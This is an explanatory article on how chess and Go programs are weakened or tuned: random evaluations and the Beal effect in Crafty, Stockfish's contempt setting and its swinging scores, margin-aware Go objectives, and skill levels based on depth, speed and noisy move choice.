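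Hermann Kaindl, who had studied when minimax search improves play and when it harms it, asked Beal whether the experiment could help with that question. Beal replied in *An Answer* (Kaindl and Beal, 1994) that he saw it as a contribution. He predicted the same effect in essentially all games that people like to play, but qualified this for Go. The number of legal moves in Go is roughly the number of empty points on the board, which falls steadily during the game and is nearly the same for both players, so there is little difference in mobility for the random scores to reflect. Beal thought the effect should appear if the evaluation also counted captured stones, but he had not tried it.

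Beal also argued that random scores respond to the number of moves at every level of the tree, while counting legal moves at the leaves measures mobility only where the search stops. He guessed that random scores might work better than the count in very deep searches.

Hyatt also uses search depth to explain why the effect surprised him in 2010, when programs searched far deeper than had been possible in 1994. A "beginner" level set this way can therefore get stronger whenever a user buys a faster computer, even though the formula stays the same.

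### The domination theorem

The averages above cover one or two plies. Levene and Fenner (1995) began a mathematical analysis of random scores in deeper trees, and their later paper gives a result for any depth, which they call the domination theorem.

If the program plays White, one move dominates another when, at every later level of the tree, it gives Black no more choices than the other move does and gives White no fewer. By the theorem, a dominating move is at least as likely to come out best in a search with random scores, and more likely if the number of choices differs between the two moves at some level.

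Levene and Fenner give an example with two moves, a and b, and a three-ply search. After a, Black has two replies, and White has three moves after each. After b, Black has three replies, and White has two moves after each. Both moves lead to six leaves, but a dominates b. Let every leaf score 1 or 2 with equal probability.

- After a, White can reach a 2 following a particular reply unless all three leaves are 1, so with probability 7/8. Black chooses the reply, so a is worth 2 only if White can reach a 2 after both replies. The probability is (7/8)² = 49/64, about 77 per cent.
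- After b, White can reach a 2 following a particular reply with probability 3/4. This must hold for all three replies, and the probability is (3/4)³ = 27/64, about 42 per cent.

Counting ties for both moves, a is best or equal best in 90 per cent of cases and b in 56 per cent.

The proof assumes that the program searches every legal move to the same depth and that all scores are independent and equally likely. Even finished games get a random score, so the program can't recognise a checkmate. The proof also assumes that, below each of White's moves, all positions at the same level of the search tree have the same number of legal moves. Levene and Fenner suggest treating this number as an average over the positions at each level. Crafty breaks most of these assumptions to some degree, so the theorem explains the tendency in Crafty's play but can't be used to predict its rating.

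The theorem also doesn't cover every pair of moves. Suppose b leaves Black only one reply instead of three. Then b restricts Black more, but a still gives White more moves afterwards, so neither dominates. Levene and Fenner calculated that a is slightly more likely to come out best if there are two possible scores, while b is more likely if there are three or more. The preference therefore depends on how many possible scores the programmer allows, which has nothing to do with chess. They left open what condition would settle such cases in general.

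There is a larger gap between choosing mobile moves and choosing good ones. The theorem does not cover who wins, so Levene and Fenner also assume that a move is better if it leaves White more choices and the opponent fewer. They cite Hartmann's analysis of grandmaster games, which found a strong correlation between mobility and winning. However, that analysis summarised individual moves and did not test whether keeping high mobility over several consecutive moves leads to wins.

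Even with this assumption, a deeper search doesn't automatically help, because a move that dominates at one depth may not dominate at another. Levene and Fenner could prove an improvement only under stronger conditions. The search must be at least two plies deeper, there must be enough possible scores, and good moves must leave White with much more choice and Black with much less than bad moves do. They could not settle whether one extra ply is enough.

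### What Hyatt measured

Hyatt tried to fix the setting by making Crafty search more slowly at lower levels, since a shallower search reduces the Beal effect. The new version ran a delay loop inside the evaluation function, which could cut the search to about 1,000 positions per second at level 1. He published a test of this version in *Current skill command (Crafty) results* (bob), with 30,000 games for nearly every level against opponents with an average rating of 2807.

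| Level | Elo | Margin | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2923 | ±5 | 30,000 | 65% |
| 90 | 2756 | ±5 | 30,000 | 43% |
| 80 | 2753 | ±6 | 11,622 | 43% |
| 70 | 2700 | ±5 | 30,000 | 36% |
| 60 | 2555 | ±5 | 30,000 | 20% |
| 50 | 2384 | ±6 | 30,000 | 8% |
| 40 | 2215 | ±9 | 30,000 | 3% |
| 30 | 1943 | ±18 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 20 | 1804 | ±28 | 30,000 | 0% |
| 10 | 1665 | ±42 | 30,000 | 0% |
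| 1 | 1548 | ±60 | 30,000 | 0% |

The noise and the slower search both change with the level, so the table can't separate their effects. For the earlier version, without the slowdown, Hyatt estimated the loss at about 200 points at level 70 and about 400 at level 50. In the table, the losses are 223 and 539 points, so the slowdown seems to matter more as the level falls.

The program loses 167 points going from level 100 to 90, but only 3 going from 90 to 80, which is within the margin of error. Hyatt, who posted before the test at level 80 had finished, was not happy with this part of the scale. Between 90 and 80, the noise more than doubles, from about 0.11 to 0.25 pawns relative to the real evaluation, but the program doesn't get measurably weaker, so noise seems unlikely to have caused most of the 167-point drop.

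This may be because Crafty's skill setting, besides changing the evaluation, also multiplied three search parameters by the skill level and divided them by 100. If the program stores these as whole numbers and rounds down, a parameter of 3 becomes 2 at levels 90, 80 and 70, and a parameter of 1 becomes 0 at every level below 100. That would produce a sudden loss at the first step and then a flat stretch. Nobody in the discussion tested this explanation.

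Hyatt warned that the ratings at the bottom of the table are not accurate, because even the weakest opponent was rated above 2600. By the standard Elo formula, a program rated 1548 should score about 0.07 per cent against opponents rated 2807. That is equivalent to about 21 wins in 30,000 games, so the rating depends on a small number of unusual results. The printed margin of ±60 accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the formula fails at such large rating differences.

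Jimbo I, a forum user, later tested level 1 against much weaker engines, with 405 games for each program. The slowed version, Crafty 23.3, scored a rating of 852, and the older version 23.1 scored 1376. Two still older versions scored about 700. These ratings can't be compared directly with Hyatt's because they come from a different pool of opponents. Within this test, though, the slowdown appears to have worked, and ratings at "level 1" varied by almost 700 points between versions of Crafty.

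In later tournaments, Jimbo I noticed that Crafty often lost on time at low levels. The losses continued in version 23.4 and with three different tournament programs. Hyatt replied that the delay loop used to slow the program could be the cause and that he would look for alternatives. A beginner might beat that version because its clock ran out, and so get little practice at winning through better play.

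### The strange result at level 0

Dann Corbit changed Crafty to accept levels from −100 to 100 and played eight versions against one another. Level 0 should have been a purely random evaluation. It came first. After 55 games per version, Corbit had these scores:

| Level | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 100 (normal) | 83.6% |
| 50 | 75.5% |
| 10 | 63.6% |
| 1 | 39.1% |
| −1 | 30.0% |
| −10 | 18.2% |
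| −50 | 0.0% |

The ratings had error margins of more than 100 points in each direction, so level 0's lead over the normal program could easily be chance. The gap between level 0 and level 1 is much too large to be chance. The three lines of code that Corbit suspected, which scale the search parameters, give almost the same result at both levels, because multiplying by 0.01 leaves hardly more than multiplying by zero. He had also wondered whether a separate branch of the code handled zero.

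A game that Corbit posted makes his second idea more plausible. Level 0 beat the normal program, but both programs reported scores of +1.06 around move 7 and −1.85 around move 23, and both searched about 15 plies deep. They would be unlikely to agree this closely if one of them were using random numbers. The most likely explanation is that level 0 switched the handicap off, so Corbit was testing two copies of the normal program. The original setting did not allow level 0, so Hyatt had no reason to make it work.

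At the negative levels, the real evaluation counted in reverse, so the program scored losing a pawn higher than keeping it. Another participant, Ralph Stoesser, proposed a small negative weight as a simple way to make Crafty play badly. Corbit's versions with negative levels played worse. But Hyatt pointed out that negative levels also reversed the search parameters, so the program searched deeper where it should have searched less. The results therefore don't show how much of the weakness came from the reversed evaluation.

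### When deeper search makes noise worse

Before Beal and Smith's experiment, theorists had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In separate papers from 1983, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied "pathological" game trees, in which searching deeper leads to worse decisions. Kaindl names Beal among the first to work on the problem. In Levene and Fenner's summary of the definition, the chance of choosing a correct move falls towards that of a random choice as the search gets deeper. Nau and Pearl showed that this almost always happens if every position has the same number of moves and the evaluation makes independent errors above a certain low rate.

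A small model shows how errors can grow. Suppose every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the side to move. In a lost position, both moves lose. The evaluation misjudges each leaf independently with a probability of 10 per cent.

In a lost position one ply above the leaves, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the evaluation misjudges either one, the search scores the lost position as won. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent, so one ply of search has nearly doubled the error. The error at the next ply depends on how many winning moves a won position has. If only one move wins, misjudging it can be enough to hide the win. If both moves win, the search misses the win only if it misjudges both.

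| Depth of search | Error on won positions, one winning move | Error on won positions, two winning moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 plies | 10% | 10% |
| 2 plies | 17% | 3.6% |
| 4 plies | 27% | 0.5% |
| 6 plies | 38% | 0.01% |

Both trees have the same evaluation and the same number of moves per position. Deeper search makes the program play worse in the first tree and almost perfectly in the second.

According to Levene and Fenner, Schrüfer found that errors in this kind of tree shrink with depth if the probability that a won position has exactly one winning move is less than 1/b, where b is the number of moves per position. Following a small error rate e for two plies shows why. A lost position has b moves that the search might misjudge, so its error rate is about b × e. One ply further up, that error usually matters only if there is a single winning move. If the probability of this is p, the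 new error rate is about p × b × e, which is smaller than e when p is less than 1/b. With 30 moves per position, the threshold is about 3 per cent.

The errors in Crafty's random scores are independent, which is one of the assumptions behind pathology. But the number of moves varies between chess positions, and the Beal effect depends on that variation. If every position in a tree had 30 moves, random scores would make every move equally likely to be chosen at any search depth. Shawul would then be right that a search can't get anything useful out of random scores, apart from any checkmates it found.

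Variation in the number of moves may be enough on its own to prevent pathology. Michon found no pathology in trees with otherwise similar assumptions where the number of moves varies randomly according to a geometric distribution. For random scores to produce good play, however, the variation also has to be related to who is winning. In a game where the player with more moves was usually losing, a deeper search with random scores should choose worse moves than picking at random. Give-away checkers, where players try to get rid of their pieces, might be such a game, but this is an untested guess.

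Whether the errors are independent also matters. Volker, the programmer of the chess engine Spike, found that adding a random pawn or even a random rook to the evaluation did not reduce playing strength much. He argued that a consistent mistake is far more damaging, such as adding a rook's value whenever a white bishop stands on a8. The search can then plan many moves ahead to put the bishop there, while fresh random errors give it no particular position to aim for.

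Spike's own handicap uses little noise. In Volker's formula, the random term grows as the target rating falls to 2050, where it reaches its maximum of 75 centipawns in either direction. Below 2050, Spike gets weaker only by searching fewer positions per second. Volker thought the noise was not strictly necessary, but he kept it because a program that sometimes overlooks the loss of a pawn seemed to him more like a weak human player. He had tuned the formula on a few games against people and had not tested it against other programs.

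## Changing the value of draws, margins and even games

A designer may want a program to play differently without playing worse. If a strong chess engine's best line scores −0.05 and it can force a repetition worth 0.00, it takes the draw, even against an opponent who would probably have lost a longer game. Contempt is a setting that makes an engine avoid such draws. Stockfish had this setting from 2012 to 2021, and its most disputed side effect was on the scores people read rather than the engine's results.

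### Two ways to avoid a draw

The older method gives drawn positions a different score. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor*, the draw score reflects how much stronger or weaker the program is than its opponent. Costalba (2012), in *Add experimental contempt factor*, gave Stockfish a version he called "very crude and very basic". Its search returned a negative score instead of zero for draws by repetition or the fifty-move rule. With contempt at 20 centipawns, a draw scores −20, so the engine plays on if its best alternative is worth −15 but takes the draw if that alternative is worth −25. A negative setting makes it look for draws.

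Overestimating or underestimating the opponent can hurt a program's results. The Chessprogramming wiki mentions a 1990 game against Mephisto in which the program Échec scored a repeated position at about +4 pawns, even though its game was otherwise almost won. The wiki also warns that a stronger program can get into danger by avoiding a draw under the fifty-move rule, as HIARCS did against TerraPi.

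Rescoring has a more basic weakness, because it only acts where the search reaches an actual draw. A bare endgame may be a certain draw, but if the repetition lies beyond the search depth, the evaluation function still scores it at about 0. That is better than −20, so the engine can exchange pieces into a dead draw without any penalty. Birchfield (2021) criticised the setting in *Stockfish no longer has contempt*, and the programmer syzygy later wrote in the same discussion that this type of contempt "has never worked well". Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) likewise reports that a neural-network engine's adjustable draw score had little effect on its choice of openings.

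Nicolet (2017), in *Dev Builds » 20171205-0625*, replaced Stockfish's version with one that changes the evaluation of ordinary positions. At the time, Stockfish computed a middlegame score and an endgame score for each position and averaged them according to how much material was left. The new contempt added a bonus for the engine's own side, in full to the middlegame score and by half to the endgame score. With a contempt of 20, positions that are otherwise equal score as follows:

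| Position | Score in centipawns |
|---|---|
| Middlegame with most pieces on the board | +20 |
| Halfway to an endgame | +15 |
| Endgame | +10 |
| Draw by repetition | 0 |

The setting works because the bonus is uneven. Exchanging into an equal endgame lowers the engine's score by up to 10 centipawns, and repeating moves lowers it by 20. Adding 20 centipawns to every score, draws included, would not change any move.

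The change clearly helped against weaker opponents. In 20,000 games against Stockfish 7, an older version, the existing engine led by 121 Elo, and the new one, with a contempt of 40, led by 154. To choose a default, Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*, tested several contempt values against the existing engine. Values of 10, 15 and 20 passed a test that checked for lost strength and 25 failed, so the default became 20.

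Vizvezdenec (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847*, followed the same policy in raising the default contempt from 21 to 24, partly "to top the rating lists". In 40,000 games at each setting against Stockfish 9, the higher value produced 484 fewer draws, 272 more wins and 212 more losses. The fall in draws is too large to be chance, but the net gain of half an Elo point could easily be due to chance. Shortly before, the programmers had also reduced the value of a pawn in endgames. This weakened the effect of contempt even though its setting had not changed, because the code multiplied contempt by the pawn's value.

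### Scores that swung with every move

A few days after the default changed, Uski noted in *New Stockfish contempt* that Stockfish oddly gave −0.11, a slight advantage for Black, after White's most common first move. Another user, jhellis3, explained that the engine had given Black a bonus of 0.20, so the score without it was about +0.09.

The bonus goes to the side to move at the root, the position the user asked the engine to analyse, and stays with that side throughout the search. Suppose White is to move in a position worth +1.00 to White. Stockfish shows about +1.20. After White plays the best move, Black is to move at the root, so the score drops to about +0.80. After Black's best reply, it returns to +1.20. Somebody following the game would think that each player had made a mistake worth 0.40.

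Stockfish's programmers tested the default in tens of thousands of games, but match testing could not reveal this problem. An engine playing White in a match only analyses positions where White is to move, so the bonus never changes sides.

The problem became public during the 2018 world championship match between Carlsen and Caruana. In *To analysis.sesse.net owner*, Vinvin (2018) asked the owner of a site that published live Stockfish analysis to set contempt to zero. The owner, Sesse, first dismissed the idea because he had never switched contempt on, but then found that Stockfish had begun to apply it in analysis by default. He had seen the swings in evaluation before and blamed them on limited search depth.

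Costalba (2012) had foreseen part of the problem. In *Fix Contempt Factor implementation*, he disabled contempt during analysis one day after adding his version of it. In April 2018, syzygy1 (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549*, added a menu that let users apply contempt in analysis to White, to Black, to neither or to both in alternation. The alternating option was the default, so applications built on Stockfish kept the swings unless their developers changed it. Birchfield complained that the Lichess interface did not let users change it, and syzygy replied that the Lichess developers could simply have set contempt to zero. Users were still confused in July 2020, when Bala (2020) asked in *Stockfish evaluation* why the engine scored equal positions in its own favour with either colour.

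Alternation also filled the engine's table of stored scores with contradictory values, as the user mjlef pointed out in the discussion Uski started. The chess engine Komodo avoided this by turning contempt off during analysis unless users chose to apply it from White's point of view throughout.

### The case for leaving contempt on

Some users thought the readers were at fault. Ovyron (2018), in *Stockfish Rollercoaster Effect*, argued that no score between a draw and a forced mate is objectively correct, and that only the differences between available moves matter. He compared two equal positions, one where each side wins 20 per cent of games and 60 per cent are drawn, and another where each side wins 30 per cent and 40 per cent are drawn. Ordinary scoring gives both a value of 0, so it does not favour the second, even when the engine's user needs a win.

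The arithmetic supports him. If a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw −0.2, the first position is worth 0.2 − 0.12 − 0.2 = −0.12 and the second 0.3 − 0.08 − 0.3 = −0.08. The values are the same for Black, so both players should choose the second. A position can therefore become more attractive to both players, and one player's score need not be the negative of the other's. Ovyron recommended running two copies of Stockfish, one for White's moves and one for Black's, and never comparing their scores.

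Robert Pope objected that contempt does weaken an engine relative to perfect play. He argued that avoiding a draw exposes the engine to blunders, and that it gains only because weaker opponents blunder more often. Ovyron had already told another critic that he expected the user to step in when avoiding the draw is wrong. That works for someone analysing a correspondence game over several days, but a website that analyses thousands of games has nobody to step in.

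Ovyron's argument works for a player choosing between moves in one position. But spectators, and programs that label mistakes, compare the scores before and after a move, and the alternating bonus adds an error to that comparison. Corbit made a similar distinction in the discussion about the live site. He did not care what an engine did with its scores during a game, but he wanted accurate scores for analysis, and called an added quarter of a pawn "a quarter pawn lie".

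Several people suggested keeping contempt in the search and subtracting it from the displayed score. Sesse pointed out that the engine would have to follow its main line to the end to know how much of the bonus to remove, since the bonus shrinks as pieces are captured. Another participant, BeyondCritics, added that contempt changes which lines the engine searches. Subtracting the bonus can correct the score for a given line, but without contempt the engine might have preferred another line.

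### A score that fed back into itself

In February 2018, Stockfish's programmers made the bonus depend on the score. According to Next Chess Move's *Introduce dynamic contempt*, the engine added a tenth of its current score, up to a limit of 20 in either direction, to a base of 18 centipawns. This makes sense because a winning side has more reason to avoid a draw than a losing one. But the current score already includes contempt from the previous round of search, so the bonus partly depends on its own earlier value.

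Let u be the score without contempt, c the base and b the score with contempt, all in centipawns and from the point of view of the side to move. In a middlegame, where the bonus counts in full, and if the engine keeps finding the same best line,

b = c + u + b/10

Moving the last term to the left gives 0.9b = c + u, so b settles at 1.11(c + u). Each round of search removes nine tenths of the remaining difference:

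| Round of search | Equal position (u = 0) | One pawn ahead (u = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Start, no contempt | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 18 | 128 |
| 2 | 19.8 | 130.8 |
| 3 | 19.98 | 131.08 |
| Final value | 20 | 131.1 |

The feedback is mild at this strength, but it makes the swings larger. In a position where White is one pawn ahead, a fixed bonus of 18 gives White a score of +1.18 when White is to move and +0.82 when Black is. With feedback, the scores are +1.31 and +0.91. The gap grows from 0.36 to 0.40, and the midpoint moves from 1.00 to 1.11, so a one-pawn lead no longer averages 1.00. Sesse, who left the dynamic part on, thought it would not cause swings. That is true when c = 0, because both sides' scores grow by the same factor, but otherwise the feedback amplifies the swings from the base.

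Later versions used a stronger link. In late 2018, BeyondCritics read the code as adding about 0.44 times the score when the score was close to zero, and gradually less as it grew. The same calculation gives a factor of up to 1/(1 − 0.44), or about 1.8. With a base of 24 centipawns, an equal middlegame position could show as much as +0.43 for whichever side was to move. This may explain why Ovyron described swings from 0.30 to −0.30 with a setting of only 24 centipawns. If the link had reached 1, the score would have kept rising until it met the limit.

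The programmers judged these changes by playing strength. The first dynamic version won 24,614 and lost 23,938 of 110,052 fast games, a lead of about 2 Elo. A revision in March 2018, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180304-1555* (2018), raised the share of draws between copies of the engine from 56 to 59 per cent, which made such tests slightly less sensitive to other improvements. In parallel search, several threads shared one dynamic contempt value while examining different moves. Next Chess Move's *Use per-thread dynamic contempt* gives this as the likely reason they skewed one another's evaluations. The programmers then gave each thread its own value.

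### What the engines offer now

Stockfish's programmers removed the contempt option in June 2021. Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058*, wrote that they had tried hard to make contempt work with NNUE, the neural network that had taken over most of the evaluation, "but nothing really worked". They did not cite the misleading scores as the reason. The patch set the base permanently to zero and kept the dynamic part, renamed "trend", for the older, handwritten evaluation. Users who wanted the option could download a version from July 2020.

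At first, syzygy thought Stockfish's own method of contempt could not work with the network, because the network doesn't produce separate middlegame and endgame scores. He withdrew this a few hours later, when he realised that a programmer could add a bonus that shrinks as pieces leave the board. Other users pointed out that Komodo Dragon, which also used a neural network, still had working contempt. So the failure seems to have been specific to Stockfish, and nobody in the discussion could explain it.

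Five months later, Nicolet (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211121-2018*, introduced a related value called optimism. Stockfish already adjusted its scores to keep pieces on the board when ahead and exchange them when behind, and optimism shifted the point at which it switched between the two. Nicolet wrote that displayed scores would stay the same on average. In 2022, a study of 15.6 million scored positions, *Regression analysis of the eval-result relationship*, found that a score of +2.00 predicted 0.80 points per game, while −2.00 predicted 0.13, rather than the 0.20 expected on a symmetrical scale. The study attributed the asymmetry to optimism, but a later test in the same discussion found some asymmetry even without it.

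atumanian (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20220917-0713*, removed the parameters that had made the formula lopsided, and VandeVondele (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20231115-1835*, simplified it further under the title "Symmetrize optimism". The contempt option has not come back. Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation and the analysis-mode setting, and the announcement of Stockfish 19 in 2026 does not mention contempt.

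Leela Chess Zero did the opposite and added a more elaborate version in 2023. Its network estimates separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The user enters a rating for one side and the rating difference between the players, and the engine adjusts the three chances to match. Sadler's *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* describes a typical use, asking for opening ideas as White against somebody rated 400 points lower. A separate setting controls whether the engine displays the adjusted or the objective evaluation, so users can get the changed moves and still see objective scores.

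Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) warns that entering a low rating does not weaken the engine, since its search still finds tactics far beyond that level. The ratings were also difficult to calibrate. To simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player in the first release, users had to enter 2750 and 2550. Sadler had entered 2700 and 2300 for a series of videos, at half strength. On the corrected scale, this simulated roughly a 2300 player against a 1950 player, and the suggestions were probably wilder than he intended.

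### Slack moves and wild moves in Go

In Go, the player with more points wins, and a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. Go programs were also designed to ignore margins. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo's position evaluator to predict the winner, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. In 2017, AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point. In its one loss to Lee Sedol a year earlier, after its position had collapsed, it played a series of moves that commentators found senseless.

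A simplified model shows why points stop affecting such a program's choice of moves. Suppose the final margin has a standard deviation of 15 points, and one move is worth 5 points more than another.

| Expected margin after the worse move | Chance of winning | Chance after the better move | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 behind | 0.38% | 0.98% | 0.60 |
| Even | 50.0% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
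| 40 ahead | 99.62% | 99.87% | 0.25 |

A 5-point difference between two moves changes the chance of winning about fifty times as much in an even game as in one the program is winning by 40 points. If a Monte Carlo program that is 40 points ahead samples 1,000 continuations of each move, about four should end in a loss after the worse move and one or two after the better one. The worse move will then look at least as good by chance nearly one time in five.

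Not all slack moves are errors. Suppose that a safe move gives up 15 points of a 40-point lead but reduces the standard deviation from 15 to 8. The chance of winning rises from 99.62 to 99.91 per cent, so the program is right to play it. When the program is 40 points behind, it has reason to take risks. A reckless move that loses another 10 points on average but raises the standard deviation to 25 increases the chance of winning from 0.4 to 2.3 per cent. Against a weaker human, a plainer move might do better, because the program's estimate is calculated as if the opponent will answer the reckless one correctly.

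This is a practical problem in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones and the stronger program evaluates its position as nearly lost from its first move. In *Balancing MCTS by Dynamically Adjusting the Komi Value*, Baudiš (2011) studied a remedy in which the program searches as if the komi, the number of points White receives for moving second, were different, so that the game looks close again. He tried starting with a large adjustment and reducing it steadily, and also varying the adjustment in response to the program's estimates of the score or of its chances. He reported better results in handicap games.

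In the model, subtracting an imaginary 40 points from the score of a program that is 40 points ahead restores the 13-point difference between the two moves. It also makes the program reject the safe move that leaves it 25 points ahead. That move wins 99.91 per cent of the time, but the program now evaluates it as a 15-point loss with a 3 per cent chance of success. The program therefore has to drop the adjustment before the end of the game, when the real komi decides the winner.

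Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, put the margin into the objective itself. His program KataGo maximises the value of winning plus a smaller term for the score:

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ the margin the program estimates at the start of its search, b the width of the board and c the weight of the term. The curve is steepest around the estimated margin and flattens on both sides, so the term encourages the program to take ordinary points but gives it little incentive to gamble on enormous gains. Wu wanted KataGo to play handicap games better and to be more useful for analysing human games.

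The formula shows how much winning probability the program will trade for points. With c at 0.5 on a 19-by-19 board, and treating the margins as certain, one point above the expected result is worth 0.8 percentage points of winning probability. Five points are worth 4.1 percentage points and forty are worth 18, which is much less than eight times the value of five. In the earlier example, when the program was 40 points ahead, the better move raised its winning probability by only 0.25 percentage points. The score term adds the equivalent of about 4 percentage points, enough to stand out from sampling noise.

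It also changes whether the program gives up points as insurance. Giving up 15 points now counts as a loss equivalent to about 11 percentage points, while the safer position adds only 0.3, so the program keeps the points and accepts a slightly higher risk of losing. A designer who wants the highest possible winning rate would consider this a side effect, but a teacher who wants each point on the board to matter would choose it deliberately.

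### Aiming for an even game

For a weaker opponent, a designer can go further and make a close game the goal. The program might choose positions with a winning chance near 50 per cent, or a margin near zero. It still has to search just as thoroughly, because it needs accurate estimates to keep the game close.

A program that aims for an even game can end up far ahead of a beginner if its search assumes the opponent will play the best reply. Suppose a move leaves the program 2 points ahead if the opponent finds the right reply and 30 points ahead if they don't. The program scores the move at 2 and chooses it as nearly even. If the beginner misses the reply, the program is 30 points ahead. The quickest way to get back to zero is a blunder that the beginner will recognise as deliberate. Losing the points slowly looks more natural, but the game stays uneven for longer.

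A 50 per cent chance of winning is also an ambiguous target. A quiet game with a margin near zero satisfies it, but so does a huge fight that one side will win by 60 points. Both score equally under the objective, though most people would call only the first a close game. The target is no use at the end of the game, because komi usually includes half a point to prevent draws, so one side has to win.

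Ikeda and Viennot (2013), in *Production of Various Strategies and Position Control for Monte-Carlo Go*, treated natural play as a separate requirement. Their program could choose a move with a lower estimated winning rate when it was ahead, but it also used a model of human moves. A weaker move that a human might choose was a better candidate than one that simply threw points away. The search still estimated winning rates in the ordinary way, so the restriction mainly affected the choice of move.

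Designers of fighting games met the same difficulty. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Based Algorithms for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (Demediuk and colleagues, 2017) describes programs that search ahead and pick actions whose predicted outcome is close to even. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Implementation of Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Fighting Game AIs Having Believable Behaviors* (Ishihara and colleagues, 2018) reports that aiming for an even fight could make a program behave implausibly against weak players. Ishihara and colleagues added a term for believable behaviour to the objective and shifted weight between it and the even result during the fight.

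## Restricting the search or the choice of move instead

A designer can weaken a chess program by making it search less or play a move other than its best, while leaving its evaluation function unchanged. Neither method adds random leaf scores, so neither produces the Beal effect that kept Crafty strong, but both have other side effects.

### Cutting the depth

Suppose a program's queen is trapped and the opponent is about to take it for nothing. The program looks three plies ahead, which covers its own move, the reply and its next move. After any quiet move, the search finds the loss of the queen and scores the line at −9. But the program can give check with a bishop that the opponent has to capture. The check, the capture and one more move use up the three plies, so the search stops just before the queen falls and scores the line at −3. The program therefore gives up the bishop. If it has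 a similar knight check, it gives up the knight on the next turn, then loses the queen anyway and ends up 15 points down instead of 9.

A game program doesn't evaluate anything beyond the last ply it searches, so postponing a loss past that point scores as well as preventing it. Programmers call this the horizon effect. *Playing Badly Well* (Rollason, 2019) describes programs that endlessly sacrifice pieces to postpone an inevitable loss of the queen.

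The usual remedy is a capture search, which follows captures past the depth limit until the position settles. If the bishop is the only piece the program can sacrifice, the capture search shows that the program still loses its queen after the check. That line now scores −12 against −9 for a quiet move, so the program keeps its bishop. But Rollason writes that a program with a capture search plays better than a middling human even at one ply, which is too strong for beginners. He gives no ratings for this.

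A depth limit is also inexact. Stockfish skips more than 90 per cent of moves and searches some lines well beyond the stated depth, so it can miss a short checkmate that plain minimax would find at a lower setting. Limiting the depth also doesn't make it play like a weak person. In Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess*, a version limited to depth 5 chose the same move as human players about 35 per cent of the time, and it matched the moves of players rated 1900 slightly more often than those of players rated 1100.

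### Slowing the search

Instead of fixing the depth, a programmer can limit how many positions the program examines per second. Volker posted his formulas for Spike in the discussion where bob published Crafty's results:

noise range = (2800 − Elo)/5, but at least 0 and at most 150

positions per second = 20^((Elo − 1100)/500 + 1)

For a target of 1800 Elo, the first formula gives 200, which the limit reduces to 150. Spike therefore adds a random number between about −75 and +75 centipawns to each evaluation. The exponent in the second formula is 700/500 + 1 = 2.4, which gives a speed of 20^2.4, or about 1,300 positions a second. At a target of 2800, Spike adds no noise and searches about 530,000 positions a second. Each doubling of speed corresponds to about 116 Elo points.

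Alexander Schmidt did the same for the engine SlowChess, without noise. He posted his speeds in the discussion that Madsen opened in *Score Inaccuracy*:

| Target Elo | Spike, positions per second | SlowChess, positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 11 | 0.2 |
| 1200 | 36 | 12 |
| 1500 | 220 | 150 |
| 2000 | 4,400 | 3,200 |
| 2500 | 88,000 | 313,000 |

The two programmers used different rating scales, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Schmidt tested his settings in eight matches against dedicated chess computers and one other engine, nearly all rated at his target. SlowChess scored 199 points from 393 games, almost exactly half. These results show that a program can be slowed to reach a target rating between about 1450 and 2450, at least against other machines.

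Slowing the search stops working at the lowest playing levels. At 0.2 positions a second, a program with 30 legal moves takes two and a half minutes to look at each one once. Hardly any search is left to remove, but the program still has an expert's evaluation function.

Volker considered his method nearly independent of hardware, because a faster computer spends more time idle. But the level of play depends on the length of the game. At 1,300 positions a second, Spike examines about 4,000 positions in three seconds and 80,000 in a minute. Spike's formula adds 500 points for a twentyfold increase, so a user who asks for an 1800 player and chooses a slow game may get one closer to 2300.

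### Playing a lower-ranked move

Madsen knew about the Beal effect and avoided it by adding errors only to the scores of the root moves, the ones available in the current position. Ed Schröder described a "Club Player" option in his engine that adds between 0 and 2 pawns to the score of each root move. The engine played in its normal style and blundered two or three times a game, "just like the average chess player".

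Hyatt objected that such a program plays several moves like a grandmaster and then one like a novice, and that people don't play like that. Uri Blass, rated near 2000, answered that most of his own moves were at grandmaster level and that the rest kept his rating down. But he added that a one-ply search could rarely refute his mistakes.

The arithmetic of Schröder's option partly supports Hyatt. If one move saves a pawn and the only alternative loses it, the program picks the losing move 12.5 per cent of the time. With 29 losing alternatives, the figure rises to 47 per cent, because one of them usually draws a high random number. But the program never gives away a knight for nothing, as beginners regularly do, because noise of at most 2 pawns cannot outweigh a loss of 3.

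Stockfish also changes only the final choice. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a program set to a skill level below 20 ranks at least four candidate moves and picks one when the search reaches a depth of 1 + level. The Stockfish source code gives the rule. Let w = 120 − 2 × level, and let g be how much worse a candidate scores than the best one. Let d be the gap between the best and the last candidate, but at most one pawn, and let r be a random whole number from 0 to w − 1. The program plays the candidate with the highest value of

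−g × (128 − w)/128 + d × r/128

At level 0, w is 120, so the first term shrinks every gap to a sixteenth of its size. A move that loses a knight counts as only about 0.19 pawns worse, and the random term can add up to 0.93 pawns. Suppose one candidate keeps material level and the other three all lose the same amount. The rule then gives these results:

| Level | Depth at which it picks | Chance of losing a pawn | Chance of losing a knight | Largest loss it can choose |
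|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 68% | 55% | 14.9 pawns |
| 10 | 11 | 47% | 3% | 3.5 pawns |
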